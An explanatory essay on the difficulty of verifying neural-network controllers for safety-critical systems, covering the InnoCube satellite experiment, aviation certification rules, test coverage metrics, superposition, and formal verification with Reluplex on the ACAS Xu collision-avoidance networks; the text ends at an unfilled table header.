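# Neural networks in safety-critical control: what distributed representation, fault tolerance and learning from examples cost in verification

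## Why put a neural network in a safety-critical controller?

An artificial neural network is a program or circuit made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its designers choose how to arrange the units, and a training procedure then sets the strengths of the connections, usually from examples, so nobody writes down the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Since the 1990s engineers have proposed using such networks to fly aircraft, run chemical reactors and stop industrial robots before they hit someone. Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can kill, injure or cause severe damage, so somebody has to show in advance that they are safe enough. The features that make neural networks attractive for control are largely the same ones that make this hard to show.

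### A control loop

A controller reads sensor values and sets actuators so that a physical system, called the plant, behaves as wanted. For example, InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities built and that reached orbit in January 2025, sometimes has to point in a given direction, such as when it turns a reflector towards a ground station. Once a second, a gyroscope measures how fast the satellite rotates, software adds up those rates to estimate the current orientation, and the controller compares the estimate with the target orientation and computes a torque. Reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels, supply the torque by spinning up in one direction, which turns the satellite in the other. Each command changes what the gyroscope measures next, so the controller and plant form a closed loop, in which an error can shrink or grow from one second to the next.

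Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, give the formula that InnoCube's standard controller uses. For a turn about a single axis, and without a small correction factor, it comes to

torque = −k_p · e − k_d · ω

where e measures the orientation error (the sine of half the angle), ω is the rotation rate, and k_p and k_d are two fixed numbers, 0.00399 and 0.0149. Suppose the satellite is 10 degrees off target. The first term then pushes it back with about 0.35 millinewton-metres. If it is already turning back at one degree per second, the second term takes away about 0.26 of that, so the controller is easing off well before the satellite arrives. An engineer can look at the two numbers, say what each of them does, and work out beforehand what would happen if one of them were larger.

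### What a network computes

A neural network can take the place of that formula. Its basic unit, the neuron, computes

y = f(Σ w_i x_i + b)

The x_i are the neuron's inputs, each w_i is a weight that sets how strongly one input counts, b is a constant offset called the bias, and f is the activation function, a nonlinear function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relations. For example, with inputs 0.5 and −0.2, weights 2 and 3, and a bias of −0.1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Kosiński and Kozłowski, 1998) describes a simple version in which f gives 1 for any sum of zero or more and 0 otherwise, so this neuron outputs 1, or "fires". Controllers today mostly use smooth functions, which let the output vary gradually.

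Neurons are usually arranged in layers. The first layer receives the sensor values, one or more hidden layers each process the outputs of the layer before, and the last layer outputs the command. The network that Djebko and colleagues put aboard InnoCube takes 39 numbers (orientation error, rotation rates, wheel speeds, magnetic field and so on, many of them for two successive seconds), passes them through three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and outputs three wheel torques. If every neuron connects to all of the previous layer, the network has roughly 11,000 weights and biases, compared with a handful of gains in the standard controller.

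Engineers use a training program to set the network's 11,000 weights rather than choosing them by hand. In the basic form of training, they collect pairs of inputs and correct outputs, run the inputs through the network, and add up the squared differences between its outputs and the correct ones. A procedure called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that total, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this process until the total stops falling. Engineers hope the network will then generalise, which means producing correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training set.

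There is no set of correct satellite torques for a network to copy, so Djebko and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the network acts in a simulator and a formula scores the results. Their formula gave the most points for staying within about one degree of the target and some for getting closer. It subtracted points for moving away or, in the later version, for spinning too fast. The last stage of training ran for a billion simulated steps, about 32 years at one step per second.

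### What safety assurance asks for

Safety engineers start from a specification, a statement precise enough to check against of what outputs the system must or must not produce for which inputs. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the system, and the specification itself, suit the real task. A controller can pass verification and fail validation if the specification contains the wrong requirement. The evidence then goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

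Civil aviation defines acceptable safety numerically. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by severity. The worst are catastrophic conditions, which would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one occurrence in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. This limit applies to each failure condition separately, although people often quote it as if it covered the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours. If a typical large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each of them gets a hundredth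 of that allowance.

In addition to the numerical limit, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which some part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the requirements or the design. Failure rates can go into a probability calculation. Engineers have traditionally dealt with errors by inspecting the design and testing it exhaustively. Where a system has too many states for that, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process in which the applicant validates that the requirements are complete and correct and verifies that the design meets them. If a neural network issues a bad command while every chip is working correctly, that counts as an error, so it falls under the part of the rules that depends on having requirements and being able to trace a design back to them.

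Kosiński and Kozłowski knew the 10⁻⁹ figure and wrote that networks in control systems should reach a similar level, but they did not say how to demonstrate that a network had reached it.

### The case for networks

Researchers at Poland's Central Institute for Labour Protection argued that neural networks have some properties typical of the brain, and that these could make them superior to standard control systems. A network can learn from examples, so nobody needs to know the procedure that leads to the solution. It can often react correctly to noisy or incomplete inputs, which they call a serious problem for standard controllers. Its neurons work in parallel, which makes it fast. It can also keep working when some of its elements are damaged.

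One of their examples shows the attraction of a network. Factories often protect workers from a robot with a light curtain, which stops the robot whenever something breaks a beam. These stops lose production, and very often nothing was in danger. A network connected to a camera would be more useful because it could estimate the size and speed of whatever is approaching and stop the robot only for something as large as a person and moving like one. But the light curtain's specification fits on one line (if a beam is broken, the robot stops), while the network's would have to define which camera images show a person approaching, in any posture and any light, and anyone who could write that down completely would have much less reason to use a network.

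The listed advantages were also mostly predictions. Most of the successes that Kosiński and Kozłowski cite are in pattern recognition and optimisation, and they say that research on safety control had been rather limited. Two of the advantages, speed through parallel work and resistance to damage, depend on building the network as a circuit with separate physical parts. A network simulated on an ordinary processor lacks these parts, and they warn that a large one may take too long for real-time control. They also concede the main objection to their proposal, which is that nobody knows all the responses the network might give, because its explicit algorithm is unknown, and that the probability of a wrong response is not zero.

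Nine years later, Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) drew up a similar list in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*. They again put learning first, and they say more exactly when it helps: when nobody can give a complete algorithmic specification at the start of development, or when people understand little about how the inputs relate to the outputs. They then list the handling of novel inputs, better performance than other methods (particularly in recognising patterns and approximating functions), and computational efficiency, since networks often need less time and memory. They no longer include resistance to damage. They give no reason, but the omission makes sense if one thinks of networks as software.

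### Why the networks stayed in advisory roles

People have objected to neural networks in safety-critical systems for as long as others have proposed them. Johnson, Hallam and Picton (1990), in *Safety critical neural computing*, complained that conventional networks could not take in prior knowledge or explain their output. Morgan and Austin (1995) of the University of York gave a diagnosis more useful to an engineer in *Safety critical neural networks*. They found that several of the ordinary tools of safety engineering had no counterpart for networks.

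The first gap was in specification. Conventional software had formal methods, which state requirements in mathematical notation, and well-established informal ones. Networks had no method that Morgan and Austin considered "rigid", meaning not open to misinterpretation. The second gap was in decomposition. Engineers handle a complicated design by dividing it into components that they can understand and check one at a time. A whole network can be a component of a larger system, but the network itself is difficult to divide into useful subcomponents, so it may stay as complex as it was. Morgan and Austin's third point was that people turn to networks for problems whose solutions are not well defined in formal terms, so verification methods that presuppose such a definition are unlikely to work. They thought that more complete testing might have to compensate.

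They wrote that it was tempting to believe that, if someone did devise a rigid way to specify networks, proving that a network conforms would be relatively easy compared with software, because a network is so simple. There is some truth in this, since a network of the kind described above only multiplies, adds and applies f in a fixed order, whereas a program may branch and loop in many ways. But nobody could say what the arithmetic ought to produce, or which part of it was responsible for what.

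By 2007 neural networks were still typically restricted to advisory roles, Kurd, Kelly and Austin report. A network could make recommendations but did not have the final decision where the consequences might be severe. Some experiments went further, such as NASA's flights of a modified F-15 with a neural network in its flight control system. Kurd and colleagues attribute the restriction to the lack of a suitable safety argument rather than to poor performance. Some developers had reached very low error rates by combining several different networks trained for the same task, but analysts could still treat each network only as a black box, observing its outputs without being able to say why they arose. Kurd and Kelly (2003) had pointed out in *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* that the behaviour of ordinary software, by contrast, is fully described and open to analysis.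 The York group proposed a set of safety criteria for a network's behaviour, together with network designs that people could read as rules. As late as 2019, Hessami and Sutherland wrote in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that proving such systems acceptably safe was considered impossible in the current state of the art.

### A learned controller in orbit

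Engineers have kept building neural network controllers anyway. In October 2025 a team in Madrid was studying whether reinforcement learning could control the orientation of small satellites in real time. Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *Can Artificial Intelligence steer a satellite?* (2025) describes this as one of the most safety-critical jobs in space. On 30 October the University of Würzburg let a neural network turn the InnoCube satellite to a target orientation, which the university calls a world first. An earlier European project planned to have a network adjust a conventional controller's commands in orbit, but it tested full closed-loop control by the network only in simulation and on the ground.

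Djebko and colleagues use a network because classical controllers take a long time to design and are sensitive to errors in the model of the plant, reasons that would have been familiar in 1998. Their flight data partly support the second reason. The real reaction wheels behaved in ways that the training simulator did not include. They sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and at low speeds they could stop responding and then jump. On 17 December the network nevertheless completed seven turns in a row, settling within one degree of the target on every axis each time. Each turn took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 in the simulator.

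In a matching series two days earlier, the standard controller reached one degree in only three turns out of seven. This is weaker evidence for the network than it looks, because nobody had tuned the standard controller for accuracy. The original mission needed only about 17 degrees, and Djebko and colleagues say they do not offer the figures as a direct performance comparison. The claim of efficiency is better supported, since one pass through the network took about 38 of the 1,000 milliseconds available on a small 40-megahertz microcontroller. But all the neurons shared that one chip, so the network's parallel structure gave no protection against losing it.

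The experiment was acceptable because of a separate monitoring module, the "Safety Cage", rather than a proof about the network. The module watched wheel speeds and rotation rates and would have switched the controller off if, for example, the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second, but it never had to. Switching the controller off is safe on InnoCube because the solar panels supply enough power even while the satellite tumbles. An airliner on final approach has no comparable idle state. InnoCube also carries no one, and on the strict definition it is hardly a safety-critical system. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well between the situations they have trained on and to fail outside them, and they call for formal verification methods to complement the cage.

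People therefore still cite the old advantages as reasons to use neural networks, and every one except efficiency hinders something a verifier would normally do.

| Claimed advantage | Verification step that it obstructs |
|---|---|
| Many parallel units share the knowledge (distributed representation) | Inspecting the design part by part: no single weight or neuron corresponds to a requirement |
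| The network keeps working despite partial damage | Detecting faults: a damaged unit may cause no visible change, so damage can accumulate unnoticed |
| The network copes with noisy, incomplete or novel inputs | Predicting responses: correct output on the inputs tested does not settle what happens on the others |
| The network learns where nobody can write the full algorithm | Checking against a specification: the examples stand where the complete requirement should be |
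| The network needs little time and memory | None directly |

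## Why can a network's weights not be reviewed like code?

The neural network for the InnoCube satellite is stored as roughly 11,000 numbers. The satellite's standard controller has two gains, and an engineer can say what each one does. A trained network's weights generally don't have separate functions like these, because of how the network stores what it has learned.

### One unit per situation, or one pattern

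*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes two ways a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things.

Suppose a robot's controller has to tell eight situations apart and set a speed for each. A local code uses eight units, one per situation, and each unit's outgoing weight sets the speed for that situation. A distributed code needs only three units that are either on or off, because three such units have eight patterns, from 000 to 111. Let their outgoing weights be 4, 2 and 1, and let the speed be the sum of the weights of the units that are on. Situation 101 then gets speed 5. If a reviewer raises the first weight from 4 to 5 to correct that speed to 6, the speeds in situations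 100, 110 and 111 also rise, because the first unit is on in those situations too. In the local code, the same correction would change only one speed.

The three units also cannot produce every set of eight speeds. If 100 has speed 4 and 001 has speed 1, 101 must have speed 5. To avoid this constraint, a network needs more units that respond to combinations of the others. Hinton and colleagues say it is generally hard to specify in advance which combinations a task will need, so they prefer to let a learning procedure find them. The designers of a trained network therefore do not decide what its hidden units stand for, and a reviewer has no document in which to look it up.

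In return, the network needs far fewer units. Ten on-off units already have 1,024 patterns. Hinton and colleagues show that the gain can be just as large for continuous quantities. They consider a point in a space with k dimensions (describing an edge in a three-dimensional scene can take six). If each of n units covers its own small zone of the space, accuracy grows only with the kth root of n, so ten times the accuracy in six dimensions takes a million times as many units. If the units cover large, overlapping zones of radius r instead, then

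accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's zone multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, without any extra units. Each active unit locates the point only roughly, but the point must lie in the small region where all the active units' zones overlap.

Distributed codes also generalise without any extra mechanism. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the network's output for gorillas changes too, as happened with situations 100, 110 and 111 above. People call this effect generalisation when they want it and interference when the items are unrelated.

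The third benefit is parallel computation. Part of a pattern can activate the rest through the connections, so parallel hardware can find the stored item that best fits an incomplete description without checking items one by one. But an inactive pattern exists only as connection strengths that could recreate it, and each connection helps to store many patterns. Hinton and colleagues conclude that nobody can point to the place in the network where a particular item is stored.

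They also say that large overlapping zones work only when few features are present at once and the right response to an input is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. They thought the second condition nearly always held for spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. Safety limits can be an exception. A robot that has to stop for anyone closer than two metres needs different outputs at 1.99 and 2.01 metres, and sharing units between those two inputs makes that harder.

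### What a reviewer does with code

Reviewers of safety-critical software trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. For a light curtain, they would look for the few lines that read the beam and stop the robot, and they would question any line that served no requirement. In a neural network, a single weight may contribute a little to every requirement. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) list this among the obstacles to certification, because fine-grained tracing is difficult when the implementation consists of layers of neurons that transform long lists of numbers.

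People choose the training data and write the training program, so these can be reviewed instead of the weights, but reviewing the data may not show whether a particular network is safe. Cheng and colleagues trained several networks on the same data to suggest motorway manoeuvres, and not all of them could be guaranteed never to suggest moving quickly towards a car alongside.

Reviewers also divide a large program into modules and check them separately. Morgan and Austin found that networks are hard to divide, and Hinton and colleagues' account suggests why. A system can have separate modules for completely different kinds of thing, but the items within a module share the same units. An engineer could therefore build a controller from one network that detects people and another that plans a path, and test each separately, but could not easily divide either network further. Kurd and Kelly,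 in *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, suggest such modular designs as a possible remedy. They also want the individual neurons and weights to be analysed, because varying a network's inputs and watching its outputs still leaves it a black box.

The remaining check is structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires its most rigorous form for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. The tests come from the requirements. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) explains that the analysis either shows that those tests are adequate or provides data for refining them. If no test reaches a line, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may not belong in the program.

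For decisions with several conditions, engineers use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the rule: each condition has to be true at least once and false at least once, and the tests have to show that it can affect the outcome independently. Take a cockpit warning that sounds if the aircraft is low or sinking fast, and its wheels are up. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

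| Low? | Sinking fast? | Wheels up? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |

The first two rows differ only in height, so they show that height matters. Rows two and three do the same for sinking, and rows one and four for the wheels.

A network whose neurons use a smooth activation function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, contains no decisions of this kind. The program multiplies, adds and applies tanh in the same order for every input. One test therefore executes every statement and satisfies MC/DC, as Cheng and colleagues point out for the similar inverse tangent function. This is almost no evidence that the network behaves correctly, because an untrained network with random weights would achieve the same coverage. Structural coverage measures the program, but the network's behaviour depends on the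 weights it reads.

Many networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive sum unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. This puts an if-statement in every neuron. Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable for these networks because the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Three layers of 64 ReLU neurons have 2¹⁹² on-off combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, although many may never occur. Testing each neuron as a separate decision would only require seeing each one on and off, which is much easier but reveals much less.

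### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, took something like this easier route. They defined neuron coverage as the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons above the threshold on at least one test) / (all neurons)

In a test on three networks that steer a car from camera images, ten randomly chosen images executed 100% of the lines of code. The same images activated only 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9% of the neurons, counting a neuron as activated if its output exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of neurons activated therefore at least distinguishes ten tests from a thorough set, which code coverage does not.

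The testing tool DeepXplore alters images both to raise neuron coverage and to make several networks for the same task give different outputs. When the outputs differ, at least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

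It is less clear how much of this success is due to coverage. Pei and colleagues ran the search with and without the coverage goal, three times each way, starting from 2,000 images of handwritten digits. With the goal, the altered images were 7 to 30% more varied, but the search found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider variety more valuable because many disagreements can have the same cause.

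Pei and colleagues also assume that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, independently of the others. To check this, they compared pairs of digit images in a network of 268 neurons. About 84 neurons were active for each image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. The researchers took this difference as confirmation. But more than half of the neurons active for one digit were also active for a different one, as one would expect from a distributed code.

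Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined whether higher coverage makes better tests. They started with sets of 100 images and altered them using two standard attack methods, which look for small changes to an image that make a network err. They added a term to these methods that pushes the neurons in a layer towards equal activity and so raises coverage. By varying the term's strength and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three qualities that a test suite should have.

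| Quality of the test suite | Strong correlation in favour of coverage | Correlation against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds defects (the network errs on the altered image) | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces an even spread of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

For the two steering networks, no correlation between coverage and defects was higher than 0.30. Most of the defect correlations were weak, whether positive or negative, so the table mainly shows that coverage is a poor indicator of a test suite's quality. Deliberately increasing coverage seems to make the tests worse, since the attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average without the added coverage term and 35% with the term at its strongest.

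Harel-Canada and colleagues showed with images of digits that a search can raise coverage without testing more of the network's behaviour. They altered 30 images of each digit until coverage was about 40% higher, and the network then classified 45% of all the images as an 8. Images of an 8 already activate more neurons, so making other digits look like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage. They also ran DeepXplore and a related tool, DeepTest, and found that many of the altered driving scenes were completely white but still had the original steering angle as the correct answer.

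The defects in this study were errors on deliberately altered images, not failures on the road. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that neuron coverage is useless, and they add that ordinary code coverage does not correlate strongly with test effectiveness either. Still, I do not think these points justify using neuron coverage as a replacement in safety reviews.

Aviation engineers use code coverage to find code that no requirement accounts for, which works because a line of code has a definite purpose. A reviewer learns nothing comparable from a neuron that stays inactive. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) raises a similar objection to coverage of a network's internal structure, because developers cannot enforce what a neuron means and can only investigate it afterwards.

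Two papers had already questioned such measures the year before Harel-Canada and colleagues published their study. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the deliberate search for errors, and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. Research on coverage measures has continued nonetheless. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, evaluate six measures, including a version of MC/DC, on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for autonomous taxiing. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) adds a measure for whole layers and still starts from the analogy with program statements.

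### Several features in one neuron

Neuron coverage would make more sense if each neuron stood for one feature, meaning a property of the input such as a curve or a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built very small networks to find out why this is often not so. The simplest one squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild x:

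h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of biases, and y is the rebuilt list. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and only two middle units. When the features were usually all present, the trained network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

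Features stored this way interfere with one another. If each of the five directions has length one, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when only feature 1 is present, its two neighbours each give a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes both. When features 1 and 3 are both present, they mostly cancel because they are 144 degrees apart. Each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each and reads 0.62. After the bias, the network reports feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, this pair occurs in only 1% of inputs, so the mistake adds little to the average error that training reduces. It would still matter for safety if feature 1 were a pedestrian and feature 3 an oncoming lorry.

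Networks can also calculate in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, although the straightforward method needs two neurons per feature and would handle only 20. When features were common, each neuron handled a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons handled several, until all of them did. At intermediate levels of rarity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. The inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly nearly all contained its main feature, so a reviewer who labelled the neuron from those inputs would get a label that seemed to fit but left out the other features.

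Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The theory also suggests that superposition should matter less in some controllers than in others. InnoCube's network receives wheel speeds and rotation rates at every step, so these inputs are far from rare. A network that steers by camera has to handle many things that are absent from most images. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which repeats the toy model with equally important features, describes an intermediate range in which features already overlap and the network still drops some of them. If a camera network had dropped the feature for an unusual obstacle, that feature would be missing from the neurons, and a reviewer could not find it by inspecting them.

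### What interpretability research can offer a reviewer

Cheng and colleagues proposed that developers trace neurons to features, rather than requirements to code, by stating the conditions that activate each neuron. They found that techniques such as deconvolution, which shows what in the input activated a neuron, achieved this only partly. One reason to expect this is superposition, in which neurons don't correspond one-to-one with features.

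Some neurons do have clear meanings. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves or other recognisable features. Researchers have used such neurons to identify circuits, groups of neurons and weights that together compute something a person can follow. According to Elhage and colleagues, this was possible only because the weights connected neurons that each had a single meaning.

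Where neurons carry mixtures, researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It rebuilds the first network's internal activity from a much larger set of units, with a penalty for using many of them at once. For the pentagon network, a good autoencoder would turn the two middle values back into five units, usually with at most one active. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a network contains and connects this to its vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in its input.

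Researchers cannot easily tell how many of a network's features such a method has found. In the toy model they know the true features because they put them in, so *Superposition as Lossy Compression* can check its method there against a simple baseline, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of middle units. For the pentagon, with directions of length one, this gives 5 / 2, or 2.5 features per dimension. A camera network has no list of true features, so researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how closely it rebuilds the activity, or by how much worse the original network performs when it uses the rebuilt version.

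Both of these are averages, and an average can look excellent while something important is missing. If a feature is present in one input in a million and the autoencoder misses it completely, the average will normally change far too little to notice. A controller that acts once a second receives a million inputs in less than twelve days. Features this rare are plausible, at least in large language models. Elhage and colleagues mention that such models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably turn up less than once in a million words or word fragments.

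Circuit analysis can also leave gaps, even in tiny networks. Elhage and colleagues explained most of one of their absolute-value networks. They found pairs of neurons in which one stored two features at different strengths and the other suppressed the worst of the interference. They could only say what they believed the few remaining weights did.

The gaps matter for a safety case because the claim is usually that the controller will never do a certain thing. Elhage and colleagues argue that listing every feature would be a large step towards such claims and would help with hazards nobody had thought of. A partial list leaves open what the missing features do. Even a complete list would not be enough. All five features in the pentagon network are known, but finding the false report of feature 2 still requires working out what happens when features 1 and 3 occur together.

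A partial explanation can still show that something is wrong. If an analyst found that a steering network's response to pedestrians depended on a feature for zebra crossings, that would be a good reason to test the network with people crossing elsewhere, or to reject it. Finding no such problem would be much weaker evidence that the network was safe.

Developers could also try to train networks without superposition. In the toy models, penalizing neuron activity is enough to do this, but it increases the error. Elhage and colleagues expect a large loss of performance in serious networks, because superposition lets a network behave like a much bigger one. A small controller might tolerate that loss, and the York group's rule-based networks are designed more directly for readability. Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing MC/DC for neural networks with formal analysis against stated safety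 properties, which treats the weights as arithmetic and does not require anyone to know what a neuron means.

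## Can mathematical proof replace inspection?

Because a network does known arithmetic with known weights, any precise claim about its outputs is either true or false. The claim usually has this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a permitted set Y

For example, X could contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y every command to turn. Testers can try only some of the inputs in X. A verification program instead searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If it shows that none exists, the claim holds for every input in X.

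### On and off

The search is easiest to follow for networks of ReLU neurons, each of which is off (outputs zero) unless its summed input is positive. If the on-off pattern of the neurons is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard method called linear programming quickly finds a counterexample or shows that this case has none. But a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

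A good program can skip most of these patterns. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or C", where some letters may carry a "not", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can evaluate a condition with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃:

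y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three values are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0; otherwise, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The network adds up the y values of all the conditions, so its output can equal the number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The result concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers train may be much easier to verify.

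### Bounds first, then cases

Verification programs avoid most of the cases by calculating bounds. From the range of each input, they work out the range of each neuron's sum, layer by layer. If a neuron's sum is positive throughout X, the neuron is always on, and the program doesn't need to split it into on and off cases.

The simplest bounds can be very loose. Take a network in which two neurons receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and whose output is

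ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The difference between the two neurons is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1], so it gives the difference the range [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1]. That range is correct, but too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, so it allows for one being at 1 while the other is at 0.

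Linear bound propagation keeps some of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below x/2. The difference between the two neurons' outputs is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by the same argument at least −1/2. This halves the range, but it is still too wide for the proof. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, both neurons output x, and if x is negative, both output 0. The difference is 0 in both cases, which completes the proof.

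Programs that use branch and bound calculate bounds, stop if the bounds settle the question, and otherwise split one neuron or one input range in two and repeat the process for each half. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools seem to be converging on this combination of bounding and splitting, run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts its bounds during the calculation. In the example above, the lower line could have had any slope between 0 and 1, and a slope of 1/2 gives the tightest result.

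Katz and colleagues took a different approach to the same goal with Reluplex, a program that extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear programming. It gives each neuron one variable for its sum and another for its output. The two may be temporarily inconsistent while the program repairs other violations, and it splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine which case applied to each of the others. With a four-hour limit per question, Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

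### From a table to 45 networks

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex with ACAS Xu in mind, a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its original design uses a lookup table, with no neural network. The designers described an encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They divided these into a grid of 120 million situations. For each situation, an optimisation method called dynamic programming scored five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. In flight, the system looks up the nearest situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

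The table holds 600 million scores and takes up more than two gigabytes, even after the designers shrank it by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this is too much for certified avionics, and that certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They wanted a version below 120 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters differed from the table in about 2% of situations and took up 2.4 megabytes.

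Training the network with the usual squared error worked poorly because the scores of the best and second-best advisories are often close, so a small error can change which one is chosen. A network trained this way reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or the others look better, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94%. The network was still 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 parameters, roughly as many as the InnoCube controller.

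Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,472 near-collisions compared with 1,451, a difference too small to show that the networks are safer. The networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table. Julian and colleagues conclude that the networks perform as well as the table, but that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state. They suggest using Reluplex to provide that guarantee.

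### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues examined networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so each network has 300 ReLUs. Each network scores the possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and used Reluplex to search for inputs that violate them.

| Situation and required output | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
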